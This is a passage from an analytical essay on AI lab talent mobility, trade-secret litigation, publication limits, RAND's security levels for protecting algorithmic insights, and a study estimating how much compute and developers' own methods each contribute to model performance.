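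In many states, an employer can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a very similar new job, and ask a court to step in before that happens. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the trade secrets law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that California's courts reject this argument. An appeal court held in 2002 that accepting it would bring back non-competes in another form. Another ruled in 2010 that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. An employer must show that somebody improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret, even if future use seems likely.

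The dispute between xAI and OpenAI tested these rules at a frontier laboratory. In the summer of 2025, eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI or accepted jobs there. xAI alleged that one of them, Xuechen Li, had uploaded Grok's entire source code to a personal account, and it sued him in August. In September a federal judge, Rita Lin, barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its confidential files had been deleted. She also temporarily barred him from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI withdrew its offer. The FBI had already searched Li's home, and he refused to answer some of xAI's questions because the answers might incriminate him. These orders came early in the case and do not establish that he stole anything.

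xAI then sued OpenAI as well and lost twice. In February 2026 Judge Lin found that xAI had described what its employees did before they left but no misconduct by OpenAI. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files or made a job depend on them. Its early victory over Li even weakened its case, because OpenAI could hardly have used the knowledge of a man who never started work there.

xAI's revised complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, xAI claimed, and wanted to hear how Grok 4 had improved. That account appears in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, along with OpenAI's denial that it ever obtained any xAI secrets. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again and did not allow another amendment. She held that asking candidates about past projects is a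 routine part of hiring, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports, and that a different rule could make employers liable whenever they did so. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

If the ruling stands, it protects one more way for know-how to spread. A laboratory can interview people from its competitors, ask what they worked on, and learn something even from those it doesn't hire. A candidate who reveals a secret may be liable, but the company interviewing them faces little legal risk unless it asked for the secret or knew it was receiving one. Apple is now suing OpenAI over its interviews. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to draw confidential information out of applicants, and more than 400 former Apple employees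 already work at OpenAI.

Even a company with a stronger case than xAI's would find it hard to prove that a rival used a secret inside an AI model. In other industries the evidence is often visible. One court let a software company's case go ahead because the defendant's product had the same odd bugs. Former employees of WeRide, a maker of self-driving cars, started a competitor that demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of them had left. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently so fast, and in 2019 a federal court in California granted an early order against the new company. But AI laboratories release new abilities every few months, so a sudden improvement proves little, and even a model's developers usually cannot trace an ability to a particular piece of code or data.

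### Non-competes in England and travel limits in China

Employers in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters, have a stronger tool in non-compete agreements. DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months and pays their salaries while they wait, an arrangement known as garden leave. Former employees complained that the wait could ruin a career. "That's forever in AI," one said, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*.

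A year's non-compete can outlast the value of many particular secrets. A researcher who left OpenAI in September 2024 and spent a year out of work would have found much of what made o1 special in a public paper from DeepSeek. The researcher's judgement would lose far less of its value, although a year away from the largest experiments may dull it. DeepMind's agreements did not prevent the losses of 2026, but they may have delayed some people's arrival elsewhere. Zeki's figures do not measure that delay.

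The British government is considering restrictions on non-competes. Its working paper of November 2025 stated no preference among a total ban, a ban below a certain salary, and a limit on length, possibly three months. Even under a limit, an employer would have to show that the length was reasonably necessary, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, supported a ban for lower earners and a time limit for everyone else. Almost all AI researchers would earn more than any likely salary threshold, so the time limit is the part that matters for them. A three-month limit would bring London's rules much closer to California's.

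In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and they don't establish how many researchers the limits affected or whether they still apply. If the limits do still apply, they come closer to stopping know-how from spreading than anything in American law, since a government can forbid a departure that an employer could only make expensive. They also show that officials, rather than the researchers themselves, control how the researchers' expertise is used.

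The limits may have made little difference to hiring. Kahn and Goldman observe that DeepSeek and Moonshot do not compete with American laboratories for the same people. DeepSeek's success with R1 suggests that a Chinese laboratory can catch up without hiring many people from San Francisco.

### Who learns from the moves

Some writers conclude that nobody can hold a lead in AI because rivals imitate advances so quickly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Staff who change jobs can explain little of that if few of them move between the two countries, but they do help to explain why the American companies stay close to one another. Meta's recovery after its hiring in 2025 fits this account. So does the history of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which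 now attracts more people leaving DeepMind than any other company does.

Researchers who leave AI laboratories keep founding companies. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to start Reflection AI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round and is valued at $5.1 billion. A small number of researchers can therefore resign together and raise money quickly. A class of experts would need that ability, among other things, to be independent of the companies that employ them.

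Researchers who leave to start companies have found it easier to raise money than to reach the frontier. By January 2026 Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion, had released no model, and Thinking Machines had lost five members of its team in a week. Anthropic succeeded, but it started when frontier training was far cheaper. A group that leaves today needs far more chips to catch up, and it must usually get them from the same suppliers and cloud companies as its former employer. The new companies could still succeed with methods that need less compute. Silver's record in reinforcement learning is presumably one reason his investors backed him.

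Sixty per cent of the people who left DeepMind went to three companies. This fits a different account, in which the same people circulate among a few employers and outsiders gain little. Axios describes the leading laboratories as a single, tightly connected system whose members invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool. Thinking Machines looks like a clear example, since much of its founding team came from OpenAI and some of them returned within about a year.

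But the leading laboratories cannot be hiring only from one another, because one could then grow only as another shrank. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly doubled or more than doubled their research and engineering staff each year, and even DeepMind, which loses out in most of these exchanges, has grown by 27 per cent a year. Zeki also finds that hiring across the sector has risen by 23 per cent a year since 2022, enough to more than double in four years. Most of the people who fill these jobs must come from outside the leading laboratories.

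Many of these researchers come from universities. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 study that used data from nearly seven million papers. It estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than average researchers ten years into theirs. This suggests that companies take young researchers with the strongest records, who would otherwise have trained the next generation of students. The estimate doesn't show how many people universities have lost, because it compares the most mobile group with one of the least mobile.

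This is the pattern Pareto expected of a healthy elite, which stays strong by taking in able newcomers. A talented doctoral student has a real chance of learning how to build a frontier model, but usually has to join one of the companies to do so. The student's university doesn't gain that knowledge unless the student comes back or the company publishes it. Outsiders can still build their own models. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre made Apertus, a language model whose data and development process anyone can examine, but they did not intend it to compete with frontier models.

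The number of employers has grown too, especially outside the United States. Mistral AI, a French company, and Anthropic gained most from DeepMind's declining share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In Asia and the Pacific, ByteDance (China), Sakana AI (Japan) and Sarvam AI (India) are increasing their share of hires in places that the older laboratories had neglected. A government that wants its own specialists has better prospects than it did when one company made half the hires in a region. But these companies still keep much of what they know to themselves, and a person who needs a model for a school or a clinic may get better or cheaper products from their competition, but nothing more.

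The researchers' behaviour suggests that many don't expect their position to last. Axios found that some think their skills will command a premium only for a limited time, because AI systems may take over more of the work of building new models. Some are taking large offers while they can, and a few want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies list. They would have less reason to hurry if they expected to belong to a secure ruling class. If these moves succeed, their wealth will depend less on their expertise and more on their assets.

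## Google DeepMind's limits on publishing, and what full secrecy would take

A laboratory cannot easily stop its researchers from leaving, but it can decide what they publish while they work for it. Google once let its AI researchers publish nearly everything, including a design that competitors later used in their products. Google DeepMind now holds some papers back. Some security experts think the leading laboratories should go much further and protect their methods as governments protect military secrets, which would also change who controls the people who know those methods.

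### The transformer paper

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation. It introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model since.

Earlier translation systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time, so a chip had to finish one word before it could start the next. A transformer works on all the words at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then combines them:

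output = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ is a table of scores for how well each token's query matches every token's key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into shares that add up to 1. Each token's output is the sum of the values weighted by those shares.

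Suppose the network is processing "it" in the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big". If the scores are 2 for "trophy", 1 for "case" and 0 for "because", and we ignore the other words, softmax gives shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. So about two thirds of what the network adds to its representation of "it" comes from "trophy".

The researchers also published the number and size of the layers, the training settings and their code. Their larger model set a single-model record for English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Many universities could therefore afford to repeat the work. A year later OpenAI used the design for its first GPT, or generative pre-trained transformer.

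All eight authors have since left Google. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar started two AI companies together, and Lukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Jakob Uszkoreit went into biotechnology and Illia Polosukhin into blockchain. Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI, returned to Google in 2024, and recently moved to OpenAI. Anyone could learn the transformer design by reading the paper, so employers and investors were presumably paying for the authors' judgement about what to try next.

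### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

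DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. A former researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* thought the company now cared more about products and less about publishing results for the public good. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

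DeepMind's six-month embargo is longer than the four months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. A strong competitor may therefore have worked out a method, or hired someone who knows it, before DeepMind's paper appears. Researchers at universities and small companies depend much more on papers, so the embargo probably delays them more than it delays the competitors it targets. The critic in The Next Web's headline runs a start-up, Iris.ai, and expects the rules to slow progress in AI generally. Companies like his benefit from free research, though he may still be right.

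Zeki Data, which counts AI researchers' moves, suggests the publication rules may also have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. Its founder told Nolan that DeepMind's record on both worsened as the laboratory tightened the rules. The timing is weak evidence that the rules were responsible, because Zeki measures the decline from 2023, about two years before the rules became public, and DeepMind was also changing in other ways. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* describes how the laboratory moved away from organising much of its science around "grand challenges" such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

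Where people went after leaving DeepMind also counts against Zeki's suggestion. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 39 per cent went to Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither company publishes how it trains its leading models. Someone who resigned mainly for the freedom to publish would be unlikely to choose either. The publishing rules may have mattered more to people who wanted a university post or were deciding whether to join DeepMind.

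### What developers still publish

OpenAI became secretive earlier than DeepMind. It described GPT-3 in some detail in 2020, but when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The table compares six well-known systems and is not a survey.

| System | Network design | Training method | Training data | What outsiders could get |
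|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, 2017) | Published | Published | Public collections of translated text | Code |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Published | Published | Proportions of each source, with two sources unidentified | Paid access |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Paid access |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | Withheld | Reinforcement learning, without details | Withheld | Paid access |
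| R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | Published | Published, with two failed approaches | Number of questions of each kind, and samples | Weights |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | Published | Technical report and three software tools | Withheld | Weights |

The Chinese developers in the table publish much more about their methods than OpenAI now does, but like OpenAI, they don't release their training data. Buck thinks this omission matters little for understanding how AI systems work. It matters more to someone who wants to build one, because choosing and cleaning data takes much of the effort.

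Published costs can also mislead. The figure of about $6 million for DeepSeek's V3 covers only the final training run, so it greatly understates the cost of catching up. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, though that hardware also served other projects.

### How much the secrets are worth

Even a laboratory that publishes nothing may have few important secrets. Buck estimates that insiders are about two and a half months ahead. He compared a job at a frontier AI company, with access to its private information, with a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know some months from now. His estimate is how far ahead the crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to his work on AI safety as the job.

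The number is his personal judgement. It is close to the median answer of the company employees he asked, but he would like somebody to run a proper survey. He is also unusually well connected, and some laboratory staff tell him things that sound like important trade secrets. A researcher in Hangzhou or Nairobi who hears no such gossip would probably gain more from the job. But an employee learns mainly about one company and still has to wait for news of the others.

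Buck was asking about safety, so his figure is little evidence of a secret's commercial value. He ranks technical advances as the least important kind of inside knowledge, below how companies train their models to behave and what unreleased models can do. A method that halved the cost of training might not affect his work, but a competitor would pay a great deal for it. He does list three technical secrets that mattered for safety.

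The oldest concerns how to divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In 2022 DeepMind published a study of a model called Chinchilla, which found that a model learns most from a fixed amount of compute when it reads about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the same compute, about 3 × 10²³ operations, would have been better spent on a model of 50 billion parameters that read a trillion tokens.

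The rule can be stated in one sentence and could have saved a company millions of dollars. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published it. Three laboratories therefore knew the rule while others kept training models that were too large for their data.

The second was that much more reinforcement learning on long, many-step tasks would not by itself make AI agents far more capable, though companies had hoped it would. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned this well before outsiders did. The third was the reinforcement learning behind o1. Outsiders now know most of what matters for safety about all three.

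Buck expects the advantage of working inside an AI company to shrink for a while, because competition pushes companies to release their models quickly. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and he doubts it could wait that long now. He thinks the advantage would grow again if one company pulled clearly ahead and no longer had to hurry.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

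Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thought the secrets were worth far more. In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that a few methods then under development would determine who built human-level AI first, and that American laboratories were doing almost nothing to protect them.

His estimate assumes that methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same compute achieves roughly three times as much each year. The gains compound to a factor of 10 over two years and 100 over four. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, so stealing their methods would help a Chinese laboratory as much as having 10 to 100 times more chips. American limits on chip exports, by comparison, might raise Chinese costs threefold.

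He claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks. Researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco, and a spy could read some of it through office windows. He still thought that companies could keep their secrets if they tried. Only a few dozen people need the full details of a given method, and trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies, unlike trading firms, sell a product that can reveal their methods to anyone who questions it.

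Aschenbrenner predicted that the crucial methods would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, by mid-2026. He correctly named reinforcement learning as the next method, and he was right that China would soon have it. DeepSeek released R1 seven months after his essays appeared. But it had published R1's training algorithm in February 2024, four months before the essays, so it was not simply waiting for an American leak. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the rest, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

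The size of his estimate can be checked roughly against the lag between American and Chinese models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give two growth rates that help. Better methods make compute about three times as productive each year, and developers use about five times as much compute each year to train frontier models. Effective compute, which counts both improvements, therefore grows about fifteenfold a year. If a company has a tenth of the leaders' chips but equally good methods, its lag should be

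log 10 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. If the leaders also had secret methods worth another factor of ten, the gap in effective compute would be a hundredfold and the lag about 20 months.

Chinese companies have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, and Epoch AI puts their average lag at seven months. The shortage of chips alone could explain that lag, which suggests that the leaders have not kept a tenfold advantage in methods. Aschenbrenner could reply that they had one and let it leak. The calculation cannot show that American secrets are worthless, because the growth rates are rough and distillation may have made Chinese models look stronger than their developers' methods alone would.

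### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the RAND report in July 2026 as a companion to an earlier one on protecting model weights. They ask what it would take to protect a given method from a given attacker, and take no position on which methods laboratories should keep secret.

Weights are easier to protect than insights because they are one large file. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights at 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours, long enough for somebody to notice. A company can also keep weights on its servers and off laptops. An insight may exist in code, a document, a slide and the memories of a dozen people, and anyone who knows the Chinchilla rule can pass it on in a few seconds. The most valuable insights are no harder to steal than the others. RAND gives the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, which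 a person could overhear on a phone call.

A stolen model can be run immediately, but a stolen insight, such as a better training method, is also useful for longer because it improves every later model. Stolen or published, a method is little use without chips, data and engineers, and a thief who lacked them could only sell it to a company that had them. Guarding methods therefore protects a laboratory mainly from its closest competitors and from states.

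The RAND researchers list 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories. Ten are ordinary computer intrusions that use faulty software, stolen passwords or badly configured systems. Another 18 involve surveillance, interception or physical access to machines and buildings. Seven use people, through methods such as bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a spy among job applicants. The rest exploit suppliers or the AI systems themselves.

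Six of the 44 do not appear in the earlier report on weights. They are former employees, elicitation (a spy drawing out secrets through friendly conversation at a conference), watching or listening from outside a building, planting devices inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away. Some of these techniques are old. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952.

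The list comes from published cases, the researchers' own experience and the judgement of 20 experts, whom RAND consulted at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and by correspondence. The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could feasibly use some of the methods, including drawing on a former employee's knowledge or using a leaked password. They worried most about staff who give something away without realising it. Most of the group worked in security and only one is listed as an expert in AI research, so they were well placed to judge how spies operate but less able to judge how much the precautions would slow research.

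### Five levels of protection

RAND sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Typical additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Monitoring of computers and networks |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; exit procedures |
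| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Separate compartments with codewords; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; travel approval; searches at the exit |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security clearances; isolated buildings; possibly housing on site |

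Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies may already meet the first two levels. Level 3 is noticeably inconvenient, but some defence contractors already work that way. No single measure is enough, because an attacker needs only one route that works.

They follow one invented researcher, Dr Chen, through all five levels. She chooses training data and needs to know how another team's new training recipe depends on the data. At level 1 she opens that team's files and reads the whole recipe. At level 2 her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3 the teams have codewords, and someone in the other team writes a version without the sensitive details. The company logs the transfer, and its monitoring system raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything before.

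At level 4 two people must approve her request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. At level 5 she does not know who works on the recipe. Administrators who are not allowed to see the technical content pass on her request, two researchers in another secure building write an answer, and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry it to her on a storage device. What took Dr Chen a few minutes at level 1 might take days. If the answer raises another question, she has to start again.

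### Life at levels 4 and 5

At level 4, the restrictions extend to researchers' private lives. Staff need permission to travel abroad, especially to countries where foreign agencies might approach them. Those with access to the most sensitive insights must report any relationship that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. It also combines records of who enters its buildings, where people travel and what they write, and investigates unusual patterns.

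Full secrecy would also change the workplace. Researchers would leave their phones and watches outside, work without Wi-Fi, and might have to open their bags on the way out. They would discuss the most sensitive matters only in soundproof rooms. They could work remotely only from approved offices, not from hotels or conferences. The company might plant slightly different false details in different people's documents to trace leaks.

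At level 5, researchers may discuss their work, even with colleagues, only in approved secure areas. The company can ban travel to risky places and may require people to live on or next to the site. Staff on the most sensitive projects belong to only one compartment at a time and may have to wait before joining another.

DeepMind's publication review resembles one of the measures at level 4, although nobody has shown that DeepMind meets that level in other ways. Reviewing papers is cheaper than building shielded rooms, and it also lets a company suppress results that embarrass it. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that in October 2026 some DeepMind researchers in Britain found a clause in their contracts barring them from criticising Google for life. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who left,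 and removed the lifelong restriction for new employees, but did not change existing contracts.

British law voids any such clause that would stop a worker from disclosing serious wrongdoing or danger in the public interest. One employee feared the clause would silence people anyway. Rules against leaking methods can have the same effect, because a researcher who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model may have to explain how it works.

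### The cost of secrecy, and who would enforce it

Secrecy slows a laboratory's own research because new ideas often combine the work of several teams. Ten teams, for example, form 45 possible pairs, any of which might find something useful together. If the laboratory divides the teams into five compartments of two, only five pairs can still talk freely, and the other 40 have to go through a process like Dr Chen's. Managers can group the teams that most need one another, but they cannot always predict which those will be. RAND's experts did not dispute that the strictest measures would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

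Aschenbrenner argues that the United States as a whole is better off if its laboratories work at 90 per cent of their speed and keep their secrets than if they work at full speed and their competitors get everything immediately. But a company that works 10 per cent more slowly for a year falls about five weeks behind an American competitor that takes no precautions. The whole country benefits from keeping secrets from China, while only the careful company is slowed down. He calls this a tragedy of the commons. It gives companies a reason to ask the government to impose the same rules on everyone.

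The comparison also assumes, probably wrongly, that a laboratory without strict security loses all its secrets immediately and that strict security keeps them. R1 followed o1-preview only after four months, and even level 5 security cannot stop another laboratory from discovering a method independently, as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind apparently did with the Chinchilla rule. Customers can also still see what a product does when the company hides how it was made, as with o1.

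Strict rules would also make a laboratory a less attractive employer. If DeepMind's rules on papers put off even a few researchers, searches and travel bans would probably put off many more, as long as a competitor offered similar work without them. If every laboratory had the same rules, researchers couldn't avoid them by changing employers, but they could still leave AI or the country. To stop them from leaving the country, a government would have to restrict travel, as Chinese authorities reportedly have for some of their researchers.

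Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies could not reach levels 4 and 5 without some government help. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI if that were its highest priority, even after a private crash programme to improve security, and that only something close to a government project would make theft unlikely. Aschenbrenner writes that such a project would need security clearances, constant monitoring and much less freedom for staff to leave, among other things. Governments have controlled experts this way before, most notably nuclear weapons designers.

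Requiring a security clearance would give AI experts a formal barrier to entry, which surgeons have but programmers don't. But doctors usually have a strong say in medical licensing, while officials decide who gets a clearance. Officials could turn away a brilliant applicant, or end a researcher's career by withdrawing a clearance. Cleared researchers would face less competition for their jobs, but they could no longer resign together and take their knowledge to investors, which is one of the few kinds of power they have independently of their employers.

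At level 5, RAND suggests limiting access to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. Many laboratories recruit worldwide. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California, so it would have to choose which government's clearance counted, and some of its researchers would lose access to methods they had helped invent.

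## What 809 models show about know-how and computing power

Secrecy protects a laboratory's lead only if secret methods produce much of that lead. If most of it comes from having more chips, a rival who learned every method would still be behind, and the inventors of the methods would matter less than whoever paid for the chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much methods and chips each contribute. It concludes that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, while companies' own techniques matter mostly in smaller models.

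### The equation

Most of the 809 are open-weight models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. Each has a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, which the researchers adjusted for lucky guesses. They estimated each model's compute from its parameters and training tokens, with the formula from the Chinchilla example (C ≈ 6 × N × D). They then fitted one equation to all the models:

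ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, y/(1 − y) is the odds of a right answer, and the logarithm of those odds is the log-odds. This scale suits test scores because scores cannot go above 100 per cent, so each extra point is harder to gain near the top.

On the right, a is a constant, c is compute and b is the gain from ten times more compute. The term δ depends only on which of three periods a model came out in, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. ν depends only on the developer and captures what a company's models have in common beyond their compute and release period, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

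The estimate of b is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's log-odds by 0.79. A model that scores 50 per cent has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. With ten times the compute, its log-odds rise to 0.79, its odds to about 2.2 and its score to 2.2 ÷ 3.2, or 69 per cent. The same increase raises a score of 90 per cent only to 95 per cent.

Dividing one of the other terms by b converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. For example, δ was 0.69 higher for models from late 2024 and early 2025 than for models from the earliest period. Dividing by b, which is 0.79, gives 0.88, and 10 to the power 0.88 is about 7.5. Over roughly a year and a half, shared progress therefore had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

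### The best models and the most efficient ones

Llama 2 70B was the best model in the earliest period of the data, scoring 30.2 per cent. The best in the last period was GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, which scored 84.6 per cent. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15 per cent. At first it was Google's Flan UL2, and later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth of the compute. The table breaks down the change in log-odds for both comparisons.

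| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The researchers estimate that the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold. That growth alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose, but GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model. Among small models, shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally and together made up for the drop in compute. If small developers are included, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell nearly 8,000-fold.

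Developers differ widely in how much they get out of a given amount of compute. The next table gives estimates for the ten main developers, each compared with a group of small ones. Mertens and colleagues state the figures for Nvidia, Microsoft and DeepSeek, and the others follow from their published coefficients.

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | Statistically clear at the 5 per cent level? |
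|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 times | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 times | Yes |
| xAI | 13 times | No |
| OpenAI | 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | 9 times | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times | Yes |
| Google | 6 times | Yes |
| Meta | 5 times | No |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | No |

The 61-fold difference is between small developers and Nvidia, which appears in the data mostly with small models, so we can learn little from it about the companies that lead the field. The data contain few OpenAI models, so the margin of error for OpenAI's efficiency runs from about a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to more than 500 times that of a small developer. The study is worst at measuring the secrets of OpenAI and Anthropic, which matter most to the prospect of a ruling class.

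Efficiency also varies within a company. After allowing for the developer, the date and the compute, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. These differences between individual models account for nearly half of all the variation in scores. Some of this variation comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do badly on academic questions. Some probably comes from luck and judgement, which would mean that even an experienced team cannot be sure of repeating its best work.

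### How reliable the compute figures are

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their leading models. For 16 closed models, the researchers used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by the consultant Alan D. Thompson (not the Neil Thompson who co-wrote the study). Alan Thompson has sometimes been right, as when Elon Musk disclosed in November 2025 that Grok-3 had 3 trillion parameters. But he bases his estimates partly on how well a model performs, so using them to show that performance depends on size is partly circular.

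The figure for GPT-4.5 looks far too high. The study puts its training at 10^27.6 operations, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's estimate is 62 times lower, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, though it too was inferred from test scores. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the training hardware is a more independent check. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic normally used for training. Even 100,000 of them at full speed for 165 days would do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly a third of the study's figure, and real training runs at well below full speed. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in the Transformer newsletter article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* thought a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips.

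The study's own results hint at the same problem. Its published coefficients predict a score of about 90 per cent for a typical OpenAI model of early 2025 with that much compute. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 per cent, the score predicted for about a quarter of the compute. OpenAI may have trained an inefficient model, but the result would be the same if the compute estimate were about four times too high.

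Like Kimi K3, many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the compute formula should count only those active parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The researchers seem to have counted all the parameters, since doing so gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the study's figure. Counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about one-eighteenth as many. Counting every parameter may be one reason DeepSeek comes last among the ten developers, although engineers admire its efficiency.

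GPT-4 shows a similar difference. LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT 4* lists 1.76 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* puts GPT-4's active parameters at around 200 billion. Using that number, the formula gives 1.9 × 10²⁵, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵.

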